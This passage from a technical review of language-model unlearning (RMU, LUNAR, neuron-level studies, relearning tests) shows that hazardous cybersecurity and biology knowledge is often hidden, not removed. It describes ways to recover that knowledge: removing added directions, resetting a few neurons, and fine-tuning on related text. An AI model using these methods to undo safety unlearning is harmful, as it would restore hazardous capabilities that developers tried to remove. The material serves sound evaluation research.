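| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's MMLU score fell only slightly overall, but it fell sharply on questions close to the forgotten topic. Its virology score dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, while its college biology score dropped only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. The retain term therefore does little to train the model to distinguish hazardous virology from textbook virology.

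### Why one added vector is enough

Suppose the trained layers add the same vector v to every forget activation, so that h = h₀ + v. If m is the mean of h₀ over the forget tokens, the best choice is v = c·u − m, and the forget term falls from

‖m − c·u‖² + S to S, where S = E‖h₀ − m‖².

S is the spread of the original activations around their mean. Adding v doesn't change the difference between the activations for any two forget inputs, so the residual stream still contains everything the earlier layers computed about them. Subtracting v recovers the original activations.

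The forget term reaches zero only if every forget token has the activation c·u, which would erase all information about the input at that layer. But with c = 300 and activations of length 10 (illustrative numbers), the term starts near 90,000 and the added vector alone brings it to 100 or less, so erasing the remaining information would reduce it little further. Even if the term reached exactly zero, the layers above ℓ would keep their old weights and any knowledge stored in them.

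The added vector disrupts the model because later layers rescale their input to a standard length. If the stream grows from length 10 to length 300, the original content reaches the next layer at about a thirtieth of its usual strength. An earlier version of RMU steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked as well.

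The choice of direction can still have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The retain term requires the vector to appear only on hazardous-looking text, which MLPs make easy to arrange. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it responds. Training can take neurons that already respond to hazardous text and turn their vectors towards u.

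### What returned when researchers removed the vector

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original on hazardous prompts. The two models' residual streams diverged sharply where the loss applies, and the norm of the RMU model's stream became much larger there. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the added vector as the average difference between the models' activations, separately for biology and cybersecurity, and removed the components along both estimates from the RMU model's activations.

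This restored about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on WMDP biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' scores, those recovery rates give roughly 54% and 35% correct. The model also stopped producing gibberish on such prompts, though some of its fluent answers were wrong, including one that contradicted a fact the original model had gotten right.

The measurement required the internal activations of both models and a set of hazardous prompts, but no answers. Like the linear map for image classifiers, it needed the original model, so it is better evidence of where the knowledge was than of what an attacker could do. Nobody had retrained Zephyr without the hazardous text as a control, but this matters less than it did for the linear map, because removing the same two directions for every question cannot add information about which of four options is right.

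In 2026, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeated the measurement on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added controls. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, closing 57% of the gap to the original model's 73.2%. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

The same analysis also examined a small sample of the model's written answers. Among answers that changed after the removal, only 40% came with reasoning that supported the correct choice, so multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge came back. Of these changed answers, 37% contradicted themselves, compared with about 7% for the original model. But the rate was also 37% on questions that the RMU model had answered correctly all along, so RMU itself probably caused much of the incoherence.

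Arditi and Chughtai attribute the accuracy that did not return to a deeper kind of unlearning. They suggest that neurons that used to help answer hazardous questions now write the added vector instead, but their experiments on this were inconclusive. The 2026 results suggest that little of the missing accuracy was permanently lost. The Llama checkpoint scored 69.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which are unlikely to teach a model virology.

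Li and colleagues had evidence that seemed to suggest RMU does remove the knowledge. Linear probes on the RMU models did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for jailbreak prompts had not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the RMU version of Yi-34B, though it needed fewer than 50 on the original.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why the search failed. The search uses gradients to choose which words to change. If the activation at layer ℓ is close to c·u whatever the prompt, those gradients are close to zero and too small to guide the search. That would be true whether or not the later layers still contained the knowledge. The probe results have a similar explanation. A model may work out its answer only after layer ℓ, and if the later layers receive mostly the added vector,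 they never form an answer for a probe to find.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget text restored the score that RMU had lowered. They claimed that RMU would protect models that a company serves from its own computers, but not models whose weights are public.

### When activations are longer than the target

Dang and colleagues also found that in Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5, RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, forget activations start out shorter than c, and training lengthens them until the loss converges. In the later layers, they start out longer than c, their length stays the same throughout training, and the forget loss does not converge.

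A short calculation suggests why c is the threshold. Let N² be the mean squared length of the original forget activations, so that S = N² − ‖m‖². The share of the forget loss that remains after adding the best single vector satisfies

S / (‖m − c·u‖² + S) ≤ N²/c².

Multiplying out the fractions confirms this, because the right side then exceeds the left by at least (N² − c‖m‖)², which is never negative. If the activations are half as long as the target, one vector removes at least 75% of the loss. If they are longer than the target, the bound gives no guarantee, and most of the loss may come from the spread of the activations, which no single vector can reduce. RMU succeeds in the layers where adding a vector is certain to reduce the loss and fails in those where it may not. We would expect this pattern if RMU lowered the loss mainly by adding a vector, although the heavy retain weight could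 also help explain it.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target longer wherever the activations are longer. The forget term becomes

E_{x∈D_f} ‖h(x) − β‖h₀(x)‖·u‖²,

with h averaged over the tokens of x and β = 5 in the reported results. If the forget activations are about equally long, the bound above says that one added vector now removes at least 96% of the forget loss at any layer. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, the change lowered accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7% on WMDP biology and from 28.8% to 26.5% on cybersecurity, and MMLU slipped from 56.8% to 55.0%. The gains over RMU were largest in the later layers. The fix makes the method work almost anywhere in the network, but it does so by making the simple solution profitable everywhere, and nothing in the new loss makes the vector harder to remove.

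*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant whose forget term has the target h₀ + c·ε, the original activation plus a random vector. If ε stays fixed, a model can bring this term to exactly zero by adding c·ε to the original activation, which loses no information about the input.

### LUNAR: choosing a vector that means "I don't know"

An RMU model produces gibberish on forgotten topics, which is of little use to an honest user. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, chose the added vector so that the model would instead say, coherently, that it cannot answer. Their method, LUNAR, starts from a reference set of prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about countries that do not exist. With a₀(x) for the original output of the MLP at one layer, the vector is

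r = E_ref[a₀(x)] − E_{D_f}[a₀(x)],

and training minimises

E_{D_f}‖a(x) − (a₀(x) + r)‖² + E_{D_r}‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖².

*TULIP* (2026) gives a version in which a coefficient on r controls how far the activations move. In its basic form, LUNAR changes only one matrix in the model, the down-projection of one MLP, which turns the activity of that MLP's neurons into the vector they add to the residual stream.

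Because only one linear map changes, the best solution has an exact formula. Let each row of H hold the neuron activities for one token, let W₀ be the original matrix, and let s be a column with 1 for each forget token and 0 for each retain token. The target outputs are then HW₀ + s·rᵀ. Shen and colleagues solve this as a least-squares problem with a small penalty λ. As λ goes to zero, and provided HᵀH is invertible, their formula reduces to

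W = W₀ + w·rᵀ, with w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀs.

The change w·rᵀ has rank one. The first factor, w, is a linear detector fitted by least squares to distinguish forget tokens from retain tokens, and the second, r, is the vector the layer adds when the detector responds. The optimum of the LUNAR loss is therefore the original model plus one detector and one vector.

On the usual scores LUNAR did very well. Shen and colleagues measured forgetting and retention together in a Deviation Score,

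100 × √(R_f² + (1 − R_r)²),

where R_f and R_r measure word overlap with the true answers on the forget and retain sets, from 0 to 1. Lower is better. On PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 with Llama2-7B, against 22.8 for the next best method and 58.6 for RMU. Across three models its lead over the other methods and retraining ranged from 2.9-fold to 11.7-fold. On TOFU, which uses invented authors, the lead was sometimes negligible (14.9 against 15.2).

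The model that had never trained on the forgotten contracts scored 34.1, far worse than LUNAR. Its guesses probably shared words with the true answers, while a polite admission of ignorance shares few. So a method can score better than retraining without removing any knowledge.

Shen and colleagues also reported that LUNAR withstands attackers with full access to the weights. In these tests, they could apply the edit at several layers. The table shows word overlap with the forgotten answers on PISTOL.

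| Test | What the tester has | Llama2-7B | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Questions only | 0.007 | 0.007–0.183 |
| Skip the edited layers | Weights and location of the edit | 0.117 | 0.100–0.180 |
| Subtract r | Weights, location of the edit and the exact r | 0.000 | 0.000–0.160 |
| Round the weights to 4 bits | Weights | 0.167 | 0.000–0.167 |
| Paraphrase the questions | Questions only | 0.019 | 0.019–0.036 |

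Subtracting r fails, which is surprising because the method works by adding r. Shen and colleagues suggest that training stops short of the optimum, so subtraction does not return each activation exactly to its old position, and that even small errors are enough to disrupt recall of specific facts. When they instead estimated the vector from the unlearned model and the forget questions, the overlap was only 0.025.

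A separate 2026 analysis reached the opposite conclusion, using a Llama-2-7B model in which LUNAR had been applied at a single layer to unlearn PISTOL contracts. The difference between the original and unlearned matrices was close to rank one, as the formula predicts. Removing that one direction raised the model's accuracy on the forget questions from about 5% to 100%.

That result required both sets of weights, so, like Arditi and Chughtai's, it locates the knowledge but doesn't describe a realistic attack. A second measurement compared the unlearned model's activations on questions it declined with those on questions it answered, without using the original weights or any information about which layer LUNAR had changed. The edited layer stood out clearly, and the estimated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the direction computed from the weights. Removing the estimated direction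 restored 45% of the answers.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In the 2026 analysis, recovery depended heavily on how much of the component was removed. Removing too much produced garbled text, and removing too little produced plausible but wrong answers. Shen and colleagues' subtraction could have failed because it removed the wrong amount, with the facts still in the weights. Even with no intervention, the unlearned model answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts, which a test with one attempt per question would mostly miss.

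The evidence against LUNAR comes from tests on one model, using invented contracts and an edit at one layer. Shen and colleagues recommend editing several layers when an attacker might skip a layer, but the 2026 analysis did not test this. Several edits might make each other harder to find by comparing activations. The original matrices would still remain underneath, though, and each edit would still be close to a detector and a vector if training came near the optimum at each layer.

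## Twenty-three language models unlearned on cybersecurity text

The tests on RMU and LUNAR each examined one or two models, so we can't infer from them how often other methods leave knowledge behind. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from several families of unlearning methods, all aimed at the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron before and after unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

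WMDP provides a forget corpus and a retain corpus for cybersecurity, as *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes. The forget corpus is ordinary text, while the test consists of multiple-choice questions. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* keeps the two formats separate in the same kind of experiment, on the grounds that this is more realistic. A method's effect therefore has to carry over to questions the model never saw in training, and making the forget corpus improbable word by word is not enough.

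### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

In the usual test, the tester gives the model a question with four answers labelled A to D and counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that always picks B scores about 25%, the same as random guessing, no matter how much knowledge it contains.

Shone and Dunlap also used a score that leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In its plainest form, the score of an answer with tokens a₁, …, a_n after a question q is

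log p(a | q) = Σ_i log p(a_i | q, a₁, …, a_{i−1}),

and the model gets the question right if the correct text scores highest.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives results for 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, but 14 of the 23 still ranked the text of the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

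The ranking of answers can stay the same after a very large drop in probability, because it depends only on the differences between answers. Suppose the four answers start with log probabilities of −8, −11, −12 and −14, and the first is correct. Unlearning lowers the correct answer's log probability by 22 and each of the others by 20. The model is then more than three billion times less likely to write the correct answer, but that answer still ranks first, at −30 against −31 for the next.

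The count of 14 would include a checkpoint on which unlearning barely worked, because that checkpoint would keep both its letter score and its ranking. The count therefore shows that many facts survived in those models, but a low score concealed them only where the letter score also fell.

We also cannot assume that the other nine models lost their knowledge, because a strong enough disturbance inside the network could scramble the ranking while leaving the facts in the weights.

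### Biases in the ranking

Ranking texts by probability has its own biases. One is that it favors short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer would score 0.125 and a six-token answer about 0.016, regardless of which was correct. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens removes this penalty on length, but favors long answers whose later words are predictable from the earlier ones. A tester can also subtract the answer's log probability without the question from its log probability with the question, which leaves only what the question adds.

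These preferences for certain wordings matter more when the test covers only questions the original model got right. Suppose wording alone picks out the correct answer on 30% of all questions, and the original model ranks the correct answer first on 60%, including all of that 30%. A model that had lost every fact but kept the same preferences would still get half of the "known" questions right, which is the threshold for "most".

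Choosing the known questions by letter score can cause the opposite error. Zephyr-7B answered 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.44, so k is about 0.25 and about 42% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A copy that had forgotten nothing but guessed afresh when ranking the texts would put the correct answer first on only about 68% of the questions counted as known.

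In these examples, a model with no relevant knowledge could score 50%, and a model with complete knowledge could score only 68%. A model trained without cybersecurity text would provide a baseline. Ranking the four answers with the question removed would also provide one and take less compute.

A good ranking also doesn't mean that the model could write the answer. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adding vectors to their activations, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers. The same problem appeared with RMU, where many of the recovered answers came with incoherent reasoning. A model that reliably picks the correct text must have the information somewhere, so recognition is enough to show that the knowledge wasn't removed, but not to show how much a misuser could get out of the model.

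### Cybersecurity text as a trigger

新智元 describes two ways unlearning hid the models' answers. In one, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal computation, and the later layers work from the disrupted result. 新智元 compares this to somebody scribbling on a student's scratch paper during an exam. Text on other topics does not cause the disruption.

Shone and Dunlap call such mechanisms "backdoor"-like. In an image classifier, a backdoor can make a small mark on a photograph trigger a false label. Here, a whole subject triggers confused output. Nobody planted this mechanism deliberately. Training produced it because it lowers the forget loss on one topic without affecting the retain loss.

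As with RMU, training can build such a trigger from neurons that already respond to the topic. Shone and Dunlap describe an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test belong to this group, and the trigger seems to have brought their scores down. This makes sense because the forget corpus and the exam questions share a subject but differ in format, length and wording. A change tied to particular sentences in the corpus may therefore not carry over to the exam the way a change tied to the subject does.

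The researchers tested the mechanism by undoing it. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' internal activations as a whole in one direction. If ŝ is a vector of length 1 along such a shift, removing the direction means replacing each activation h with

h − (h·ŝ)ŝ.

With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing this single direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, so every model gained at least 25 points. The biases described above cannot easily explain this gain, because the four texts have the same lengths and wordings before and after the removal. Some of the gain could come from restoring the model's general preferences for certain wordings, but in the example above those preferences gave a score of no more than 50%.

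CUT is also what Li and colleagues first called their steering method, before they replaced it with RMU, which uses a random target vector. Steering activations in one direction should produce a shift in one direction, so the result for CUT is the less surprising of the two.

Before the removal, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half of the questions. If both sets of percentages refer to the questions the models had known, these models are among the nine that failed the ranking test, yet they still had most of the answers. In that case, more than 14 models kept their knowledge. For the rest of the nine, a low ranking could mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, disturbed the model along several directions, or damaged its ability to process any technical text.

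### Answers that form and then disappear

新智元 reports a different pattern for gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no frozen reference model) and TAR (which trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning). The correct answer seems to take shape about halfway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. The neurons that suppress it were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times stronger, and up to several hundred times stronger with TAR.

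A neuron that is active on every token works much like a bias. If its activation is always about a and it writes the vector d, it adds about a·d to the residual stream whatever the text is about. Amplifying it tenfold adds a further 9a·d. In the last layers, little computation remains, so the added vector almost directly raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others.

A short calculation suggests why gradient ascent would pick such neurons. Multiply the output of neuron i by a factor s_i, and let g(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at token t. Then

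∂L/∂s_i = Σ_t a_i(t)·(d_i·g(t)).

A neuron that is always active contributes to every term, while one that fires on one token in a hundred contributes to only one term in a hundred. If the always-active neuron's output vector usually makes the actual next word less likely, its contributions add up. This is the language-model counterpart of Zheng and colleagues' result for the bias of a missing class.

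But such a neuron is also active on retain text. If amplifying it had the same effect everywhere, the model would get worse at everything and the retain loss would rise. So in a model that still writes well, the amplification must be stronger on forget-like text, or some other change must cancel it on other text. An effect only loosely tied to the topic would also fit these methods' weaker results on the letter test.

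Late suppression leaves the ranking of answers largely intact because the four answers to an exam question tend to use similar technical vocabulary, and a fixed push against that vocabulary lowers the probability of all four together. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that small weight changes near the output can shift probabilities sharply, which is consistent with this explanation.

Suppression is also weak protection. Anyone with the weights could try to read the answer from the middle layers, before the suppression begins, without reversing it.

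### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Each model in the study has about 460,000 neurons. In several of the unlearned models, the researchers reset a few dozen neurons, roughly one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place.

This experiment copies weights from the original model, which gives it a weakness that removing a direction does not have. If those few dozen neurons had stored the facts, unlearning would have deleted the facts by changing the neurons, and the reset would have put the facts back. Recovery would then not be evidence that the unlearned model still contained them.

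In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide evidence against this reading. They switched off neurons to see how many a model needs to recall a fact. According to 新智元, erasing a fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons are hardly enough to hold one such fact, let alone the answers to a range of exam questions. The altered neurons were more likely interfering with facts stored elsewhere. Still, 18 facts are a small sample, and the recovery brought back only some answers in some models.

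The companion study also gives an idea of what real removal looks like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American author who fits the remaining clues, rather than falling silent or producing gibberish. We expect removing a fact to have a similar effect in a ranking test, with a plausible wrong answer ranking above the correct one.

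### When two features share a direction

Training might hide an answer instead of deleting it because deletion damages other knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospel's author.

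Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this conflict in a network small enough to measure every part of it. An input x has 16 features, each present with a probability of 0.1. The network compresses them into four numbers and tries to reconstruct all 16:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

E is the encoder, U is the decoder, b holds one bias per output, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Some features have to overlap because the network represents 16 features with only four numbers. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis, and the task is to stop the network from outputting B without harming A.

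Let u and v be vectors of length 1 along the directions of A and B, and let ρ = u·v. Projecting out v leaves A with a squared length of 1 − ρ². If ρ is −1, this is zero, so deleting B deletes A as well. When the directions overlap only partly, a skewed linear map can keep u exactly while sending v to zero. However, this map turns u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), into u, which has length 1. It therefore stretches everything along u − ρv, including noise, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99.

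Acting on the output avoids the conflict. Samanta and colleagues trained the network to minimise

E[ (1/16) Σ_i (x̂_i − x_i)² + x̂_B² ],

where the last term penalises any report of B. If B's true value is t, the best output is not zero but t/17, which one finds by minimising (y − t)²/16 + y². Simply dividing B's output by 17 can therefore reach the optimum for a fixed encoder, provided that the output was already as accurate as it could be. The smaller output indicates B's presence exactly as well as before. The entropy loss in the three-class example had the same flaw.

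The table shows averages over 30 networks. Detection is the probability that an input with B gets a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change to the network | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction from h | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train decoder and biases to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
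| The same, then restore B's old bias | 0.820 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the direction more than doubled the error on A. Training the decoder did not affect A, but it pushed B's output below zero almost everywhere, so ReLU clipped it to zero. Restoring a single number then recovered most of the network's ability to detect B.

Recovery was incomplete. In a larger set of 100 such networks, restoring the bias detected 35.5% of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This is partly because of the shared axis. An input with A at 0.3 contributes the same amount to h as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell them apart.

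Another attempted reversal replaced the clipped output with the absolute value of the score before clipping. B's output rose when B was present, but it rose even more when only A was present, and detection fell to 0.159, far below chance. A tester who looked only at inputs containing B would have counted this as a recovery. Ranking answer texts guards against that mistake because it compares the correct answer with three wrong ones, so a change that raises all four equally doesn't improve the correct answer's rank.

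Networks can also learn opposed directions on their own. When Samanta and colleagues let networks learn their own encoders, features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs. That share rose to 48% as the researchers made the two features occur together less often. Password crackers and the Gospels also seldom appear in the same text, so language models may learn opposed directions for them too.

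So far the encoder was fixed, which guaranteed that B's signal would survive inside the network. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). Suppressing B at the output is therefore the easier solution only when training cannot easily change the representation.

To find out what had weakened B, the researchers took networks with a suppressed B output, unfroze the encoder and trained them on different parts of the loss. They then tested how well a linear probe and a more flexible probe built from decision trees could detect B in h.

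| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, B present in some inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, B absent from all inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

The term that penalises B did little to weaken its signal. Most of the work came from the retain loss, even though that loss does not involve B's output at all. B occurs independently of the other features, so inside the network it only disturbs their reconstruction. If v is now B's full contribution to h, Samanta and colleagues show that, when the rest of the network stays fixed, the error on the other features is

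L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv,

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs and H measures how strongly each direction in h affects the other outputs. Gradient descent on this error shrinks every part of v that those outputs can pick up. But even after that, the tree probe detected B well above chance. The remaining signal was faint, and adding a little noise to h brought this probe down to 0.506.

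The retain loss can weaken B only if B appears in the retain inputs. Language-model unlearning usually resembles the row in which B is absent, because developers choose retain text with little hazardous content, as Li and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models follow the same dynamics, and hazardous knowledge, unlike B, is not independent of everything else a model knows. But if the comparison holds even roughly, the usual choice of retain data removes the only pressure that weakened the hidden feature in the small network.

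## Retraining and prompting tests: what recovery proves

A language model that scores 25% on four-option questions may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them behind an added vector or a few amplified neurons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that does not depend on the score. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, treated as random because the fact could have been otherwise. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method fully removes the answer if and only if

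I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Had the true year been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data.

By this definition, a very low score can indicate knowledge. A model with no information would get about fifty of a hundred such two-way questions right. If a model gets all hundred wrong, reversing its answers gives the correct answer to every question.

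Scores can also fall while the response still contains the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes an example in which an unlearned model was asked what language an author writes in. The probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the word "English".

A better test has to try to bring the answer out, and must do so without supplying it.

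### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger split a set of facts at random into accessible facts A and held-out facts V. The developer unlearns both. An attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in A, and tries to raise accuracy on V. The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the strongest attacker with the least:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ accuracy on V of Attack_A(U_{A∪V}(θ)) ].

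Their attack fine-tunes the model to state the facts in A again. If unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, fine-tuning on A should also restore the model's ability to state the facts in V, but it should not if unlearning removed the facts.

They ran this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in A and 157 in V. Three datasets tested facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a subset of WMDP. The fourth paired random names with random birthdays, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, each tuned so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained questions. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

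The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. Deeb and Roger also made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, but the attack still recovered the forgotten years, so protecting other abilities was not what prevented removal.

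The ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing already has a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 52.8%, which closes 79% of the gap between guessing and the original, so most of the knowledge has still been recovered.

The researchers also used accuracy on V to choose the best combination of six learning rates and six epochs. This matters little, because a choice among 36 candidates carries about 5 bits of information, while the answers to 157 four-option questions carry 314 bits.

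Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on A, so the attack taught it almost nothing about V. For the opposite check, they built a model that certainly still held the facts, by training only the first half of its layers to learn the birthdays and then only the second half to unlearn them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on A brought it back to 83%.

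Without that restriction on the layers, however, the recovery rate for birthdays stayed below 35% after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, although it was high after RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is close to what a model that never saw them would score. The first two methods may therefore have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is superficial and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts just before it has to forget them, could make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

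### Why the facts must be independent

An earlier version of the birthdays dataset accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays. With that version, fine-tuning on A did recover the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and incorrect answers, which reversed the verdict on two of the three methods. They do not explain how so small an overlap had this effect, and one wrong birthday would not reveal the right one.

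Real knowledge overlaps much more. Some WMDP questions test the same fact in slightly different words, so Deeb and Roger removed every question that resembled another too closely, leaving 785 of 3,260. Distinct facts can also support each other. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can infer an apparently erased fact from related knowledge, even when its confidence in that knowledge is low. If fine-tuning restores one fact and the model infers a related one from it, the recovery still matters for misuse, but it doesn't show that the weights still stored the second fact after unlearning.

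Deeb and Roger say that their method does not cover skills such as writing code, which nobody could divide into two independent parts. The method can also miss hidden facts, because restoring A would not restore V if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### Relearning from public text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether an attacker can restore unlearned knowledge without having any of the forgotten facts. They made models unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts, then fine-tuned them on paragraphs of general background that GPT had written from public articles. The paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. The researchers asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model rated the responses from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent, the average rating fell to 1.27 after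 unlearning and rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning. With NPO applied through small add-on matrices, Zephyr-7B's rating fell from 5.92 to 1, then rose to 5.08.

These ratings probably overstate how much knowledge the models recovered. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, and fine-tuning on any coherent prose would repair some of that. A fluent model without the hazardous knowledge would still score above 1 for a relevant but vague answer, so its rating would be the right baseline.

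An experiment with copyrighted text provides stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on general facts about three of the characters, with no text from the excerpt, and prompted it with the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages. Its continuations overlapped with the real ones much more than before the fine-tuning, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. General facts about the characters could not have supplied the exact wording of the passages, so it must have survived in the weights.

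Hu and colleagues studied why unrelated text can help a model recover unlearned knowledge. They used lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". How often the model produced "Mark" again depended on how often the pair had appeared in each list.

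| Fine-tuning | 1 appearance | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| After 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| After 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Their explanation is that the forget loss lowers the probability of each token but leaves the associations between tokens in place. Once "Anthony" is likely again, the model produces "Mark" after it.

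In the same experiment, English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while a list of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relearning text should be related to the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that the relation that matters most is shared sentence structure, and that a shared topic plays only a limited role. Breaking up the rigid sentence patterns of the forget set made relearning much less effective. This fits a suppression mechanism that responds to the form of a sentence. Fine-tuning on any sentence of that form would weaken it. If so, a model that resists relearning after more varied training may only have a suppression mechanism that covers more forms.

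### When the test supplies the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that many recovery tests cannot show whether the knowledge survived unlearning or the test introduced it.

Feng and colleagues began with fine-tuning. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Because they are invented, facts about one should not reveal facts about another. Accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. The questions evidently contain regularities that a model can learn, perhaps in how the correct options differ from the wrong ones.

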